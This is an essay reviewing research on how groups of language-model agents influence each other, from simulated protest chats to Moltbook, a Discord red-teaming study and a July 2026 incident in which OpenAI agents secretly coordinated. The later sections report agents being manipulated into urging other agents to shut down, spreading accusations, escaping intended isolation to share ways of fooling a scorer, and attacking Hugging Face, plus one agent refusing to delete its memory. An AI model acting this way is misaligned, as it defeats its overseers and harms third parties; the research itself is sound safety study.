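This misunderstanding is less likely in the protest chat, because the official's role is stated openly from the start. But if the official keeps defending the road because the instructions require it, the protesters may make a similar mistake and take this as proof of bad faith.

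### Does hostility feed on itself?

Pile-ons depend on hostility growing through a conversation, and that growth was uncommon in the simulated prison. Persistent hostility mostly stayed level, or peaked in the first few messages and then declined. Campedelli and colleagues also tested whether toxicity in one agent's message predicted toxicity in the other's next message. The link was statistically significant in at most 25% of conversations in any scenario, and they conclude that the agents weren't reacting to each other's hostility.

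The test doesn't support a conclusion that strong. With no more than ten messages from each agent, it could easily miss a moderate effect. Chance alone should produce significant results in about 5% of conversations, so a rate as high as 25% doesn't clearly show that there is no effect.

Pressure on Atlas tended to grow. GPT-5.2 went from moderate pressure to threats within four turns, while Grok and Gemini escalated more steadily. DeepSeek threatened to shut Atlas down in nearly every conversation, but in longer ones it often went back to polite requests. Atlas never attacked anyone, so the escalation was a response to its repeated refusals.

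When an agent becomes hostile may depend on the source of its hostility. An agent playing a harsh guard can be harsh from its first message, while an agent with an unfinished task has more reason to push each time it fails. A protester with an aggressive persona might insult the official from the start, while one trying to make the official withdraw the plan might become threatening only after several refusals.

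### How the rest of the group responds

In *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, Fukui (2026) observed how groups of ten agents handled scripted pressure. Unlike in a pair, other agents could join an attack, defend its target or stay silent. Over 16 turns, an automated facilitator moved from harmless topics to sexual pressure, shaming, threats of exclusion and tests of loyalty. Agents could talk publicly, whisper to chosen members or write a private monologue that only the researcher saw. Fukui ran more than 600 of these simulations in Japanese and English, with four models and several kinds of ethical instruction.

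The three channels were meant to reveal differences between what agents thought privately and how they behaved in public. For Llama 3.3 70B in Japanese, a short list of ethical rules increased Fukui's measure of this "dissociation", and adding reasons for the rules reduced it. None of the other three models showed the same pattern. The Llama simulations came from Fukui's earlier study, so their agreement with its findings isn't an independent replication.

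The measure is questionable. It adds the frequency of private monologue to the frequency of protective words and subtracts the frequency of sexual words, without testing whether an agent's private thoughts contradict what it says in public. A group that reflected a lot in private, defended its members in public and avoided sexual talk would score as highly dissociated, though most people would say it had behaved well. The score also leaves out whispers, which might have shown members organising against someone.

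Other counts suggest that ethical vocabulary is a poor guide to how agents deal with each other. GPT-4o mini repeated the wording of its ethical instructions more closely than the other models in nearly every condition. But its agents considered conditions, other viewpoints or alternatives in only about 4 to 8 phrases per simulation, compared with about 44 for Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet's agents also referred to other members by name or circumstances about 275 times per simulation, compared with 54 for GPT-4o mini. Some of this difference is due to Sonnet's longer messages, and naming someone can be part of an insult or a defence.

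A companion paper, *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), draws a more useful distinction for studying pile-ons. An agent can defend a particular person or object to a particular act, or it can call for group harmony. Saying "let's support each other" after someone has coerced a member sounds protective, but it doesn't name the harm or ask anyone to stop. If one protester threatens the official and another replies that everybody should stay respectful, a word count might record the reply as protective speech even though nobody has challenged the threat.

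The companion study also varied how many of the ten agents were instructed to refuse coercion and protect vulnerable members. In English, groups with more of these agents scored lower on an index of group pathology. In Japanese they scored higher, but in a later comparison of three models, only one showed this reversal. The index rises with monologue and sexual words and falls with protective words, so it doesn't measure attacks on a target. Taken literally, Fukui's description of how the scores were standardised would make the average zero in every condition, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

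Fukui intends the simulations to study pathology that emerges in a group, as distinct from pathology that an experimenter induces. Agents aren't instructed to comply, but the coercion is scripted, including punishment for those who resist. The experiment can therefore show how a group responds to abuse from above, but it provides much less evidence about whether members would start a campaign against another member.

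### What a test of a pile-on would need

None of these studies tests a pile-on, because none lets several agents attack one target while varying the attacks that came before.

| Study | Who could attack whom | Where the hostility came from |
|---|---|---|
| Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold | One debater and its opponent | Instructions |
| Campedelli and colleagues | One guard and one prisoner | Instructions in some conversations, roles alone in others |
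| Compassion in Machine Learning | One peer or manager and one subordinate | The subordinate's refusal |
| Anthropic | Each of three agents and the other two | Conflicting orders |
| Fukui | A scripted facilitator and ten agents | The script, followed by the agents' own responses |

We can't predict how a group will behave by scaling up the hostility between two agents. The experiments on conformity suggest that an agent might join in because others have attacked, but it might also object, or decide the official has heard enough. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold acknowledge that debates between two agents may miss the effects of coalitions and majorities.

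A direct test could start from one fixed transcript of the protest chat. The official defends the road in the same words each time, and no protester's persona mentions hostility. The experimenter inserts zero, one, two or four hostile replies from scripted protesters, and a live agent playing another protester writes the next message. Repeating this many times for each version would show whether earlier attacks make the live agent more likely to attack.

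Two comparisons would help identify why the live agent attacks. In one, the scripted protesters object as often and at the same length, but politely. If the live agent attacks equally often after these messages, it's responding to the opposition rather than the abuse. In the other, the protesters insult the absent mayor instead of the official. If the live agent then insults the official, a hostile tone is spreading through the chat, but the group isn't necessarily singling out a target.

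The official's words have to stay the same because a provocative message could lead five protesters to attack independently of one another. A chat in which everyone is live would have this problem. Studies that observe agents on the agents' own social networks have it too, so they can show that hostile replies cluster but not why.

Live groups are still needed to find out how far an attack spreads, but average toxicity would measure this poorly. Suppose five protesters speak once each, in turn, and each has a 10% chance of attacking, plus 20 percentage points for every earlier attack. A round then contains 0.74 attacks on average, and three or more protesters attack in 9.1% of rounds. If each protester instead attacks independently with a probability of 15%, the average is almost the same, at 0.75, but three or more attack in only 2.7% of rounds. The official would face such a pile-on more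 than three times as often in the first group.

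## When an opponent joins the group

The official in the protest chat faces five protesters who already agree with one another. They can fail by attacking the official, each encouraged by the previous attack, or by dropping their position out of politeness or deference. The example below shows both failures, using replies invented for illustration.

### One message, two bad endings

The shopkeeper, the parent, a gardener, a cyclist and a student spend their first five messages agreeing that the road would ruin the park. Only the student knows that the objection period ends on Friday, but hasn't mentioned it. The official then joins, greets everyone and says that the city will fell 40 of the park's 200 trees, which the planning document confirms. The official also says that the road will bring more customers to the local shops, a forecast for which the document gives no evidence.

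| Who replies | If attacks feed on one another | If the protesters give way |
|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | Disputes the forecast and calls the official a liar | Thanks the official for coming and welcomes the forecast |
| Parent | Repeats the insult and says the 40 trees are a lie too | Accepts the 40 trees and says that isn't so bad |
| Gardener | Mocks the official's greeting and asks who is paying for these lies | Apologises for the group's earlier tone |
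| Cyclist | Tells the official to leave the chat or regret it | Suggests that the group support the road |
| Student | Adds another insult and doesn't mention Friday | Agrees with the cyclist and doesn't mention Friday |

In the first version, the shopkeeper starts with a reasonable objection, but the parent reuses the insult against a correct number. By the end, the group has rejected a true claim along with a doubtful one.

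In the second version, the parent is right to accept the number but wrong to treat it as a reason to stop objecting, since someone who opposes losing 200 trees can also oppose losing 40. Nobody asks for evidence for the forecast, and the official's politeness isn't evidence about the road. We can't tell from the transcript whether the later protesters deferred to the official or followed the shopkeeper.

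A better reply would accept the 40 trees, ask where the forecast comes from, and continue to oppose the road.

Agents might reject even a number they can check. *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found similar behavior in GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. The researchers gave an agent a persona and a question, then showed it conflicting answers from two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar one. Agents that had answered correctly on their own were more likely to adopt a wrong answer when it came from the similar peer. When the dissimilar peer was right and the similar one wrong, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored the correct answer. The preference for the similar peer nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the descriptions of the peers.

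This is a stronger warning than the experiment with Blue and Green groups gives, because an agent learns more about its peers from a persona than from a colour. Still, a shopkeeper and a city official who have both read the same planning document are in a better position than these agents, who had no document to settle the question.

### The incinerator experiment

No published study appears to test the protest chat with language-model agents. Earlier protest simulations, such as *Toward an agent based distillation approach for protesting crowd simulation* (2013), modelled how protesters and police moved and fought, not what they said to each other.

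The closest experiment is in *Beyond Preset Identities* (Zhang, Song and Wang, 2026), which simulated a community where the government wants to build a waste incinerator on a vacant plot. Of the 30 GPT-4o agents, ten were environmental advocates who opposed the incinerator, ten supported it for jobs and growth, and ten were neutral. A human researcher then joined as a new resident and argued either for the environment or for development, using either facts and reasoning or emotional appeals, which made four conditions. After 21 time steps, interviewers asked the agents for their final views and how much they trusted the newcomer.

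When the newcomer argued rationally for the environment, 90% of the neutral agents moved to the environmental side, and some supporters of the incinerator softened their position. Emotional appeals for the same side did less. Rational arguments for development had little effect on the neutral agents or the advocates, and they also cost the newcomer trust. The average trust score was about 7.9 out of 10 after rational environmental arguments. It was 1.3 points lower after rational arguments for development, and 1.8 points lower after emotional ones. (Emotional environmental appeals also scored 1.0 point lower, so tone accounts for some of the difference.)

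The 90% is nine agents out of ten. The experiment had no condition without the newcomer, so we can't tell how many of the nine would have moved anyway, though some probably would have. Zhang and his co-authors repeated the experiment with three other models, and the average final stance was on the environmental side of neutral in every condition. The newcomer who argued for the environment was therefore pushing agents in a direction they already tended to go.

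In the protest chat, an official who wants to fell trees for a road has to overcome both the protesters' personas and the model's own leaning, so I expect rejection to be the more likely failure. If the protesters opposed a wind farm instead, the official's case would match the model's leaning, and the protesters would be more likely to give way.

Some agents changed their stance while reporting low trust in the newcomer. Zhang and his co-authors measured stance and trust on seven-point scales, then counted the agents whose stance had moved by at least one point and whose trust was three or lower. Among GPT-4o agents exposed to emotional appeals for development, 40% met both conditions. The paper describes this as hypocritical and suggests that sustained emotional pressure made the agents comply without agreeing.

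The measure can't show that emotional pressure produced compliance, because it counts movement in either direction. An advocate who disliked the newcomer and became more opposed to development could also count. If the pressure had produced compliance, we'd expect agents who heard emotional appeals to end up closer to the newcomer's position than those who heard rational arguments, but they didn't. The average final stance was 4.3 after emotional appeals for development and 4.2 after rational ones, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is fully environmental.

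According to the abstract, smaller models never showed this pattern because they change their stance only when they trust the speaker. But Qwen-3-8B showed it in 6.7% of agents under the same emotional appeals. Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 0%, but its agents rated their trust in the newcomer at 6.9 out of 7 on average, so hardly any could have met the low-trust condition. Gemini 2.5 Flash had rates of 3% to 13%, and its agents barely changed their stances.

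After emotional environmental appeals, agents from all three groups started conversations with the supporters of development, which Zhang and his co-authors interpret as moral aggression. Their evidence is a count of who talked to whom, so some of these conversations may have been civil. The count is still relevant to pile-ons because it shows that one newcomer's message can direct a community's attention to the agents who disagree with it.

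### A new resident and a city official

The new resident differs from the official in at least three ways. The resident has to live with the decision and can choose a side, while the official represents the body that decides and has been told to defend its plan. The resident joined a divided community with ten potential allies on either side, but the official has no allies. The resident was a person who could adapt to the conversation, and the official in the protest chat is another agent.

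The official's title may have less effect than expected. *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) paired an agent labelled "General Public" with an authority to discuss which of two pieces of writing was better. The authority was an office-holder such as a judge or manager, a respected figure such as a mentor, or an expert. On one set of texts, GPT-4o's agreement with the authority's first verdict rose by 2 to 3 percentage points by the fourth turn when the authority was an office-holder, and by 7 to 8 points when it was a respected figure or an expert. The paper reports the same ordering for DeepSeek R1, but its figures for that model show no clear difference.

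Whether the authority took a position mattered more. The GPT-4o agents moved sharply towards its choice when it preferred one of the two texts, but didn't follow it when it rated them equal. The researchers attribute this to the authority's persistence, since it held its view while the other agent was flexible. An official with orders to defend the road will also be persistent, but the protesters have positions of their own to defend, unlike the member of the public in the study.

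Status seems to have some effect on persuasion too. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) compared conversations in which the persuader had higher status with those in which it had lower status. High status helped more with small models such as Llama 3.1 8B than with larger ones such as GPT-5, though it made some difference for all.

Zhang and his co-authors also simulated a café with ten agents, in which the owner had the highest rank. The owner lost influence by not taking a clear side, while a regular customer with strong opinions briefly dominated the conversation. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single simulation that the researchers interpreted by reading the dialogue, but it fits the idea that a firm stance gives an agent more influence than high rank does.

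### Agents that lose their role

A protester may give way for reasons other than the official's influence, since agents also lose their assigned positions without much pressure. An early study shows how hard it is to distinguish this drift from the effect of pressure. In *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) put five GPT-3.5-Turbo agents with different national personas into discussions of international relations. Each agent answered a survey question privately before and after the discussion. Some groups were told to collaborate, and others to debate and stand by their opinions.

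The agents failed to stay in their roles in several ways. Some voiced the others' opinion in the discussion but returned to their own in private, which fits normative influence. In the debates, 15.6% of the final private answers matched neither the agent's original answer nor any opinion voiced in the discussion. In 3.1% of debate messages, an agent claimed a nationality that wasn't its own. Both problems were less common when the agents collaborated (8.9% and 0.3%), so telling agents to stand firm seems to have made them less consistent.

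But many of the private answers would probably have changed without any pressure. An agent that disagreed with the other four at the start changed its private answer in 53% of cases, but this is weak evidence of conformity because the four in the majority changed theirs 46% of the time. Even when all five had agreed, 29% gave a different answer afterwards. The experiment had no control group in which agents answered twice without a discussion.

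Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, ran that comparison with six current models, including GPT-6 Sol. Six agents with personas of Korean citizens, three starting on each side, discussed a policy question for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides. When the same agents wrote their contributions without seeing anyone else's, the groups ended with nearly the same average split in five of the six models. Asking the question again with no discussion changed about 16% of GPT-6 Sol's answers.

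So a protester who ends up supporting the road may have been moving toward that view before the official spoke. About half of the researchers' agents changed sides when their starting position went unstated, but far fewer did when a single line restated it. The protesters' personas say that they oppose the road, which should help them keep that position.

Jang and colleagues also showed each agent an argument against its own position and varied the argument's stated source. In every model, fewer agents switched positions when the argument came from another participant than when it had no source, and in five of the six models an expert was more persuasive than a participant. Agents switched most often when told they had made the argument themselves in their previous turn, and 81% to 93% of them did so. This suggests that an agent that concedes a point to be polite can end up changing its own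 position. If the parent writes that losing 40 trees isn't so bad, that sentence may change the parent's later messages more than anything the official writes.

In longer conversations, an agent may start to speak for the other side. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 2,500 conversations between two agents, most of them a customer and a seller. In one, an agent meant to book a hotel room started to talk like the hotel. Depending on the model and setting, an agent took on its partner's role in 5% to 70% of conversations, typically after seven or more turns. Reasoning models did so in 32.8% of conversations on average, only slightly less often than other models, at 37.7%. About 93% of all conversations ended in a deal, so a developer who checked only whether the agents reached one would have missed the problem.

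These were pairs with a natural reason to agree. A group of five protesters might stay in role better, because each member would keep hearing the protesters' case from the other four. It might also do worse, because each protester who changes sides gives the rest another example to follow. No experiment here tests which of these happens.

Interviews may not reveal that an agent's role is fading. *Stable Personas* (2026) found that in long conversations, agents kept describing their personas the same way while showing less of them. A protester could therefore say that it still opposes the road after it has stopped arguing against it. Sometimes a role fades because of an ordinary software fault. According to *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), some agent programs lose the original instructions when they resume a saved session, and the agent's identity then depends on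 the conversation that follows.

A protester may also keep its position but stop talking. In *Think-Before-Speak* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), agents in a simulated town hall on climate policy updated a private record of their reactions before deciding whether to speak. Agents that recorded more pressure to stay silent were less willing to speak, and those that recorded more conflict with their own views were more willing. But the model generates both the reactions and the willingness to speak, so the link may only show that it writes a consistent account.

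### When the newcomer is a person

The newcomer in the incinerator experiment was human, but the researchers measured only the effect on the agents. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on people. They had 93 participants discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents, which agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other. Everyone heard the same arguments, whether from one agent or divided among several, so the conditions differed only in how many agents seemed to hold the view.

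When the agents disagreed with participants, people who faced three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who faced one moved 0.16 points away. Five agents didn't persuade people significantly more than one did, and Song and colleagues suggest that the participants were resisting. Psychologists call it reactance when people push back because persuasion feels like a threat to their freedom to choose. *When AI Talks in Groups* (2025), an article from NUS Computing at the researchers' university, says that influence dropped with five agents and compares their united disagreement to a pile-on.

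The evidence that five agents persuade less than three is weaker than it sounds. Song and colleagues report no significant difference in persuasion between those two groups, which had only about 30 people each, and they didn't measure reactance. But when participants described the agents' influence in their own words, the share who described some change of opinion rose from 18% with one agent to 29% with three and 37% with five.

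The evidence that people felt pressure is more consistent. Only 3% (one person) said they had felt pressure to agree with one agent, compared with 12% (four people) for three agents and 20% (six people) for five. These numbers are small, but ratings of normative influence were also higher with several disagreeing agents than with one. One participant compared the five agents to a high school clique. Ratings of informational influence didn't differ significantly. People apparently felt outnumbered but didn't treat the extra agents as extra evidence, which is sensible when the agents may all run on the same model.

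Some of the pressure came from how the software ran the discussion. A host agent summed up by naming the agents that agreed with each other, and two participants said this made them feel like the odd one out. A moderator in the protest chat could make a human official feel the same way by announcing that all five protesters reject the plan.

When the agents agreed with a participant, five agents made that person's opinion more extreme than three did. A human who joins the protesters' side could therefore become more strongly opposed to the road without learning anything new about it.

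In debates between two agents, rude agents won more often, but the agents in Song's experiment pressured people without being rude. A human official could feel ganged up on in a chat where every message is polite, and a filter for toxic language wouldn't detect the pressure.

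## What agents do on their own social networks and chat servers

Agents post on social networks built for them, where they can choose whom to follow and when to reply, and some run for weeks on ordinary chat servers. Records from these places show what agents do when nobody has set them a quiz question or a debate, but they are weaker evidence about causes than experiments, in which researchers control what each agent reads. If two agents that follow each other write similar posts, one may have influenced the other. They may also have connected because they were already alike, which sociologists call homophily, or both may have picked up the same trending topic.

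### A year on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai resembles X, except that all its users are agents. Most start with a backstory, a persona of about 150 words. The program repeatedly prompts each agent to choose an action, such as posting, replying, looking up trending posts or following someone. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million English posts that 32,000 of these agents wrote between April 2023 and May 2024.

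To separate homophily from influence, Hashemi and Macy looked at when the similarity between agents appeared. When choosing whom to follow, agents were already 1.91 times as likely to choose a similar agent, which is homophily. The researchers then grouped connected agents by the length of their connection and found that the similarity of their posts grew about sixfold over a year. Similarity also grew among 4,805 agents without a backstory, so matching backstories can't be the whole explanation.

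This is consistent with influence but doesn't establish it. Agents can unfollow each other, so the pairs still connected after a year may have been the most compatible. All the agents may also have drifted towards the same popular topics. Comparing connected pairs with unconnected pairs over the same months would show how much of the growth depended on the connection. Hashemi and Macy call their work descriptive rather than causal.

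Their other evidence has a similar problem. A classifier predicted an agent's political leaning better from its backstory and the posts and opinions of neighbouring agents than from its backstory alone (69.2 versus 64.2 on a 100-point score). But if agents follow others like themselves, their neighbours' views will help predict their own even if no agent changes another's mind.

Thirty-one percent of the agents published at least one toxic post, but the average agent wrote about 220 posts. If every agent wrote that many and each post had the same chance of being toxic, one toxic post in about 600 would be enough to produce the 31%. The classifier also scored each post by itself. Many of the toxic posts were about humans in general, under hashtags such as #KillAllHumans, which isn't bullying because no participant is the target.

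Toxic agents didn't cluster together much. On a scale where 0 means that toxic and non-toxic users mix at random and 1 means that each group follows only its own members, the agents scored 0.064, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two human networks. Toxicity also didn't reliably attract attention. About 80% of the toxic agents got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, while the other 20% got far more on their toxic ones.

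Hashemi and Macy also report that political polarization was stronger among agents than in human networks on one measure, but political sorting was much weaker on another. Both measures describe how liberal and conservative agents connect, so they don't show whether discussion made a like-minded group more extreme.

### Votes and comments on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum similar to Reddit, opened to agents in late January 2026, and humans could only watch. According to Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, about 200,000 verified agents joined, over two million more signed up but took little part, and Meta bought the site in March. In the article, computer scientist Ming Li says the agents don't change over time. The article also reports that votes and comments don't affect them.

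In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) took blocks of ten consecutive posts by the same agent and picked out the three with the most votes and the three with the fewest. If votes influenced what agents wrote, the agent's next ten posts should have resembled the popular ones more. They didn't, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.

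In a second test, the researchers compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. Relative to a random post from the same day, the later posts were no closer than the earlier ones to the post the agent had commented on. The researchers tested the effects of the votes an agent received and the comments it wrote, but not of the comments it received. Both tests could have missed an agent that changed its mind after five others criticised it.

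In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a month of activity by 148,000 agents and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that social rewards pull agents away from their personas. For each agent, they compared how closely its posts matched its stated persona before and after its most upvoted post. The match got worse for 71% of the 9,214 agents they could test, with average similarity falling from 0.345 to 0.256.

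I doubt the votes caused this. The agents' posts and comments drifted from their personas over time anyway, with average similarity falling from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 after a week. The test also has no comparison group of agents that received no such reward. The personas seem to have had little influence on what the agents wrote even at the start. When Feng and colleagues paired posts and comments with other agents' personas at random, the median similarity was 0.49, higher than the tested agents' average even before their most popular post.

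Spam may account for part of the decline. On 9 February, agents published more than 356,000 posts in a token-trading format called mbc-20, 96% of that day's total. An agent that started trading tokens would have moved away from almost any persona, whether or not anyone had voted for it.

The spam provoked something like peer pressure. Of 886 posts that discussed it in communities with other interests, 305 were complaints, some from communities the spam hadn't reached. Feng and colleagues describe this as norm enforcement, but a complaint only enforces a norm if it changes somebody's behaviour, and counting complaints can't show that.

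### Who was really posting

An observer of Moltbook often can't tell whether an agent is responding to its peers or to its owner. People have admitted writing some of the most alarming posts themselves, and Fortune (2026) reported that conversations about exterminating humanity appeared to be largely fake. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which used the timing of posts to separate human-directed from autonomous activity, found that four accounts had produced 32% of all comments, about 12 seconds apart. Statistics on how agents comment may therefore substantially reflect a few people's software.

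*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that activity and popularity on Moltbook follow statistical patterns also seen in human groups, but that nobody can fully verify how autonomous the agents are. The patterns alone don't show that the agents act on their own, because people directing them could produce similar patterns.

*Form Without Function* (2026) uses a better method for studying causes, comparing agents' behaviour before and after Moltbook changed the instructions it gives them. Hard constraints changed behaviour overnight, while agents largely ignored soft guidance. Posting volume, comment rates and spam shifted with the instructions, but the agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary didn't, which suggests that those habits come from the models. So when thousands of agents suddenly start to behave alike, they may all have received a new instruction rather than influenced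 one another.

### Does hostility spread in a thread?

Feng and colleagues also looked for contagious hostility, which is closer to a pile-on. They had a language model label each post and comment for open antagonism towards another agent. Under hostile posts, 13.7% of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. When an early comment was hostile, 25.9% of replies to it were hostile, compared with 11.1% otherwise.

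These differences are large, but they could arise without any contagion. Suppose one thread in ten is about something provocative, and 30% of the comments there are hostile, compared with 3% elsewhere. Suppose no commenter reads any other comment. A second comment will be hostile 17% of the time when the first one was, and only 5% of the time when it wasn't. The first comment predicts the second because both respond to the same provocation.

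Even if hostile comments do make hostile replies more likely, those replies aren't necessarily part of a pile-on. The label shows whether a reply is hostile but not whom it attacks, so an agent that attacks the aggressor to defend the victim is counted the same as one that joins in. Most hostile comments received no reply, and the replies to the rest were mostly neutral.

Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) analyzed almost 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*. Negative posts attracted many more replies than neutral or positive ones, but most of the replies were neutral, and there was little sign that negativity carried over from one day to the next.

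This doesn't really contradict the *MoltNet* figures. Hostility can make further hostility several times more likely and still die out, because only 13.7% of the comments under hostile posts are hostile. A target who draws many replies may still face several hostile ones. At these rates, 50 replies to a hostile post would include about seven hostile ones, while ten replies to a friendlier post would probably include none.

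Moltbook may also be a poor place to look for escalation, because its agents rarely have long exchanges. Two-thirds of the posts in *MoltNet* received no comments. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that conversations went no deeper than four replies, a depth the protesters could exceed within a minute of the official's arrival.

### Six agents on Discord

In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to trick, pressure and break six agents on the chat platform Discord. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe the results in *Agents of Chaos*. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, could run commands on their own machines, and kept their notes and instructions in files they could edit. People started most of what happened, and the researchers were looking for possible failures rather than estimating how often they occur.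 But we can follow each case message by message, which the studies of large networks don't allow.

In the clearest case of one agent influencing another, a researcher separately asked the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the agents later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was probing both their systems with the same pattern of requests. Mira asked their owner for guidance, then agreed with Doug and promised to refuse such requests.

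This looks like useful informational influence, since Doug supplied a fact that Mira lacked. However, the researchers found no lasting record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira may have agreed in the chat and later behaved as before.

The same two agents showed how agreement can create false confidence. A researcher emailed them both, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both correctly suspected a trick, but they checked by asking the Discord account whether it was genuine, and an impostor would also have said yes. One of them then called the other's matching verdict "good redundancy", although both had relied on the same faulty check.

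Bad instructions could also spread between agents. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to adopt a "constitution" for the server, kept in a document the researcher could secretly edit. In one edit, the researcher declared a holiday on which Ash should try to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused such edits about half the time, but the researcher reworded them until it complied, and Ash sent manipulative emails to another agent. Ash also shared the constitution with a third agent without being told to. Sharing the document doesn't show that the third agent obeyed it, so this case shows only how an instruction could spread.

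In another case, a researcher posing as Ash's owner told it that a named person was planning violence and asked it to tell others. Ash emailed its whole contact list, and only an unrelated suspension stopped it from posting on Moltbook. A pile-on might start this way, with one agent presenting an accusation to many others as fact, but the researchers don't describe any agents joining in.

Agents also refused to cooperate. A researcher asked one to publish a fake system announcement with hidden instructions for other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address and post false warnings about deleted data. The agent decoded the instructions and declined.

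In the case closest to bullying, the aggressor was human. The agent Ash had published six researchers' names without asking, and one of them complained. The complaint was fair, but the researcher rejected each remedy and demanded a bigger one. Ash deleted the names from its memory files and eventually agreed to leave the server. It announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but kept replying whenever somebody new addressed it.

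Ash refused to delete its entire memory file, even after another agent argued that losing its memory wouldn't end its identity. After an hour of pressure, it had promised to leave the server, but it immediately decided to stay when its owner told it that the server belonged to Ash. It is encouraging for developers that one message from the owner could reverse the promise, but only if someone with authority is watching the chat.

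### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as influence. Li and colleagues mainly measured the subject matter of posts. A protester who moved from disputing the official's figures to insulting the official would still be writing about the road and the park, so a measure of topic might barely change. In research by James Zou of Stanford University, agents compromised with everyone instead of deferring to an expert, which suggests that the non-experts influenced them too much. Science News, however, describes this failure to defer as another sign that agents can't influence one another.

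*This is Your AI on Peer Pressure* (Garcia, 2025) illustrates how much findings of peer pressure depend on how it is defined. Garcia studied 228 long conversations between agents and treated mirroring each other's way of communicating as the sign of peer pressure. Garcia detected it in 79.1% of conversations with full reasoning models, 32.8% with light reasoning models and 5.0% with models that didn't reason. Yet the simplest models matched each other's language most closely, which Garcia dismissed as mechanical copying.

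Testing that distinction takes more than observation, such as comparing what each agent wrote in the group with what it would have written alone. Garcia's study, posted without peer review on Zenodo, a public repository, reports only correlations. One is puzzling: among the non-reasoning models, questions had a correlation of 0.578 with a conversation's recovery from breakdown, even though almost none of those conversations recovered.

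The time agents spent together varies just as much. Chirper's agents had up to a year, while the Moltbook paper was finished about three weeks after the site opened. The paper's comparison of 20 posts before and after a comment also mainly describes very active agents, which were the most stable in its data. The average agent in *MoltNet* wrote only seven posts.

An agent may also never read the message that is supposed to influence it. In the pilot for *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), a randomised experiment on whether agents pick up misconduct from a teammate, 36 agents decided to submit their work before they were notified of the teammate's message, and none of them opened it. Someone looking only at their conduct might have concluded that they had resisted a bad influence. Researchers studying Moltbook could make the same mistake, because they can see what an agent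 wrote but not everything it read.

Memory is probably the main reason for the disagreement. Other agents' messages can affect an agent only while those messages, or some trace of them, are in its context. The journalist Evan Ratliff, who built a company staffed by agents, once asked them about their weekend. One claimed to have gone hiking, and several others, who could read that answer, told hiking stories of their own. A Moltbook agent that comments on a post and writes its own post the next day may have nothing from the earlier exchange in its context.

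The sources disagree on whether Chirper's agents have a memory. Hashemi and Macy say that each agent remembers its past posts and actions, while Li and colleagues list Chirper's agents as having no memory and Moltbook's as having one. The two teams may mean different things by "memory", since a log of past actions isn't the same as notes that an agent writes for itself.

The agents in the protest chat share a transcript, which makes them more like Ratliff's staff than like two strangers on Moltbook. The lack of lasting influence on Moltbook is therefore little reason to expect them to ignore one another.

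## The July 2026 message board of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them later attacked another company. Many of the OpenAI agents read one another's messages for hours or days while working on similar tasks, whereas most agents on Moltbook had only brief contact with each other. Investigators could also read the agents' written reasoning, which researchers who study public posts can't see.

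The fullest account of how the agents influenced one another is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages.

### A request for help

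OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a security test in which each agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of text as proof. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which should have worked alone. Some of the 898 tasks may have no solution. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of them.

On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that others were using the same internal software store, and left a request for ideas there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The first agent concluded that many others had independently discovered messaging at the same moment, apparently without realising that they had copied it.

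The group also shared a more serious mistake. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the required text without doing the task. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version made no such check, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the text it already had. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer.

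The paper gave the agents a good reason to expect the check, so this doesn't show that they believed whatever their peers wrote. They also had little chance to discover the mistake, since an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer and couldn't report back in the usual way. The group corrected itself on another question, where evidence was available. Some agents blamed a series of unexplained restarts on a lack of memory, but others posted counterexamples and the idea lost support.

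### From about 20% to over 90%

The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they hoped to find information about how the scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026) describes the attack as an offshoot of their joint effort to cheat.

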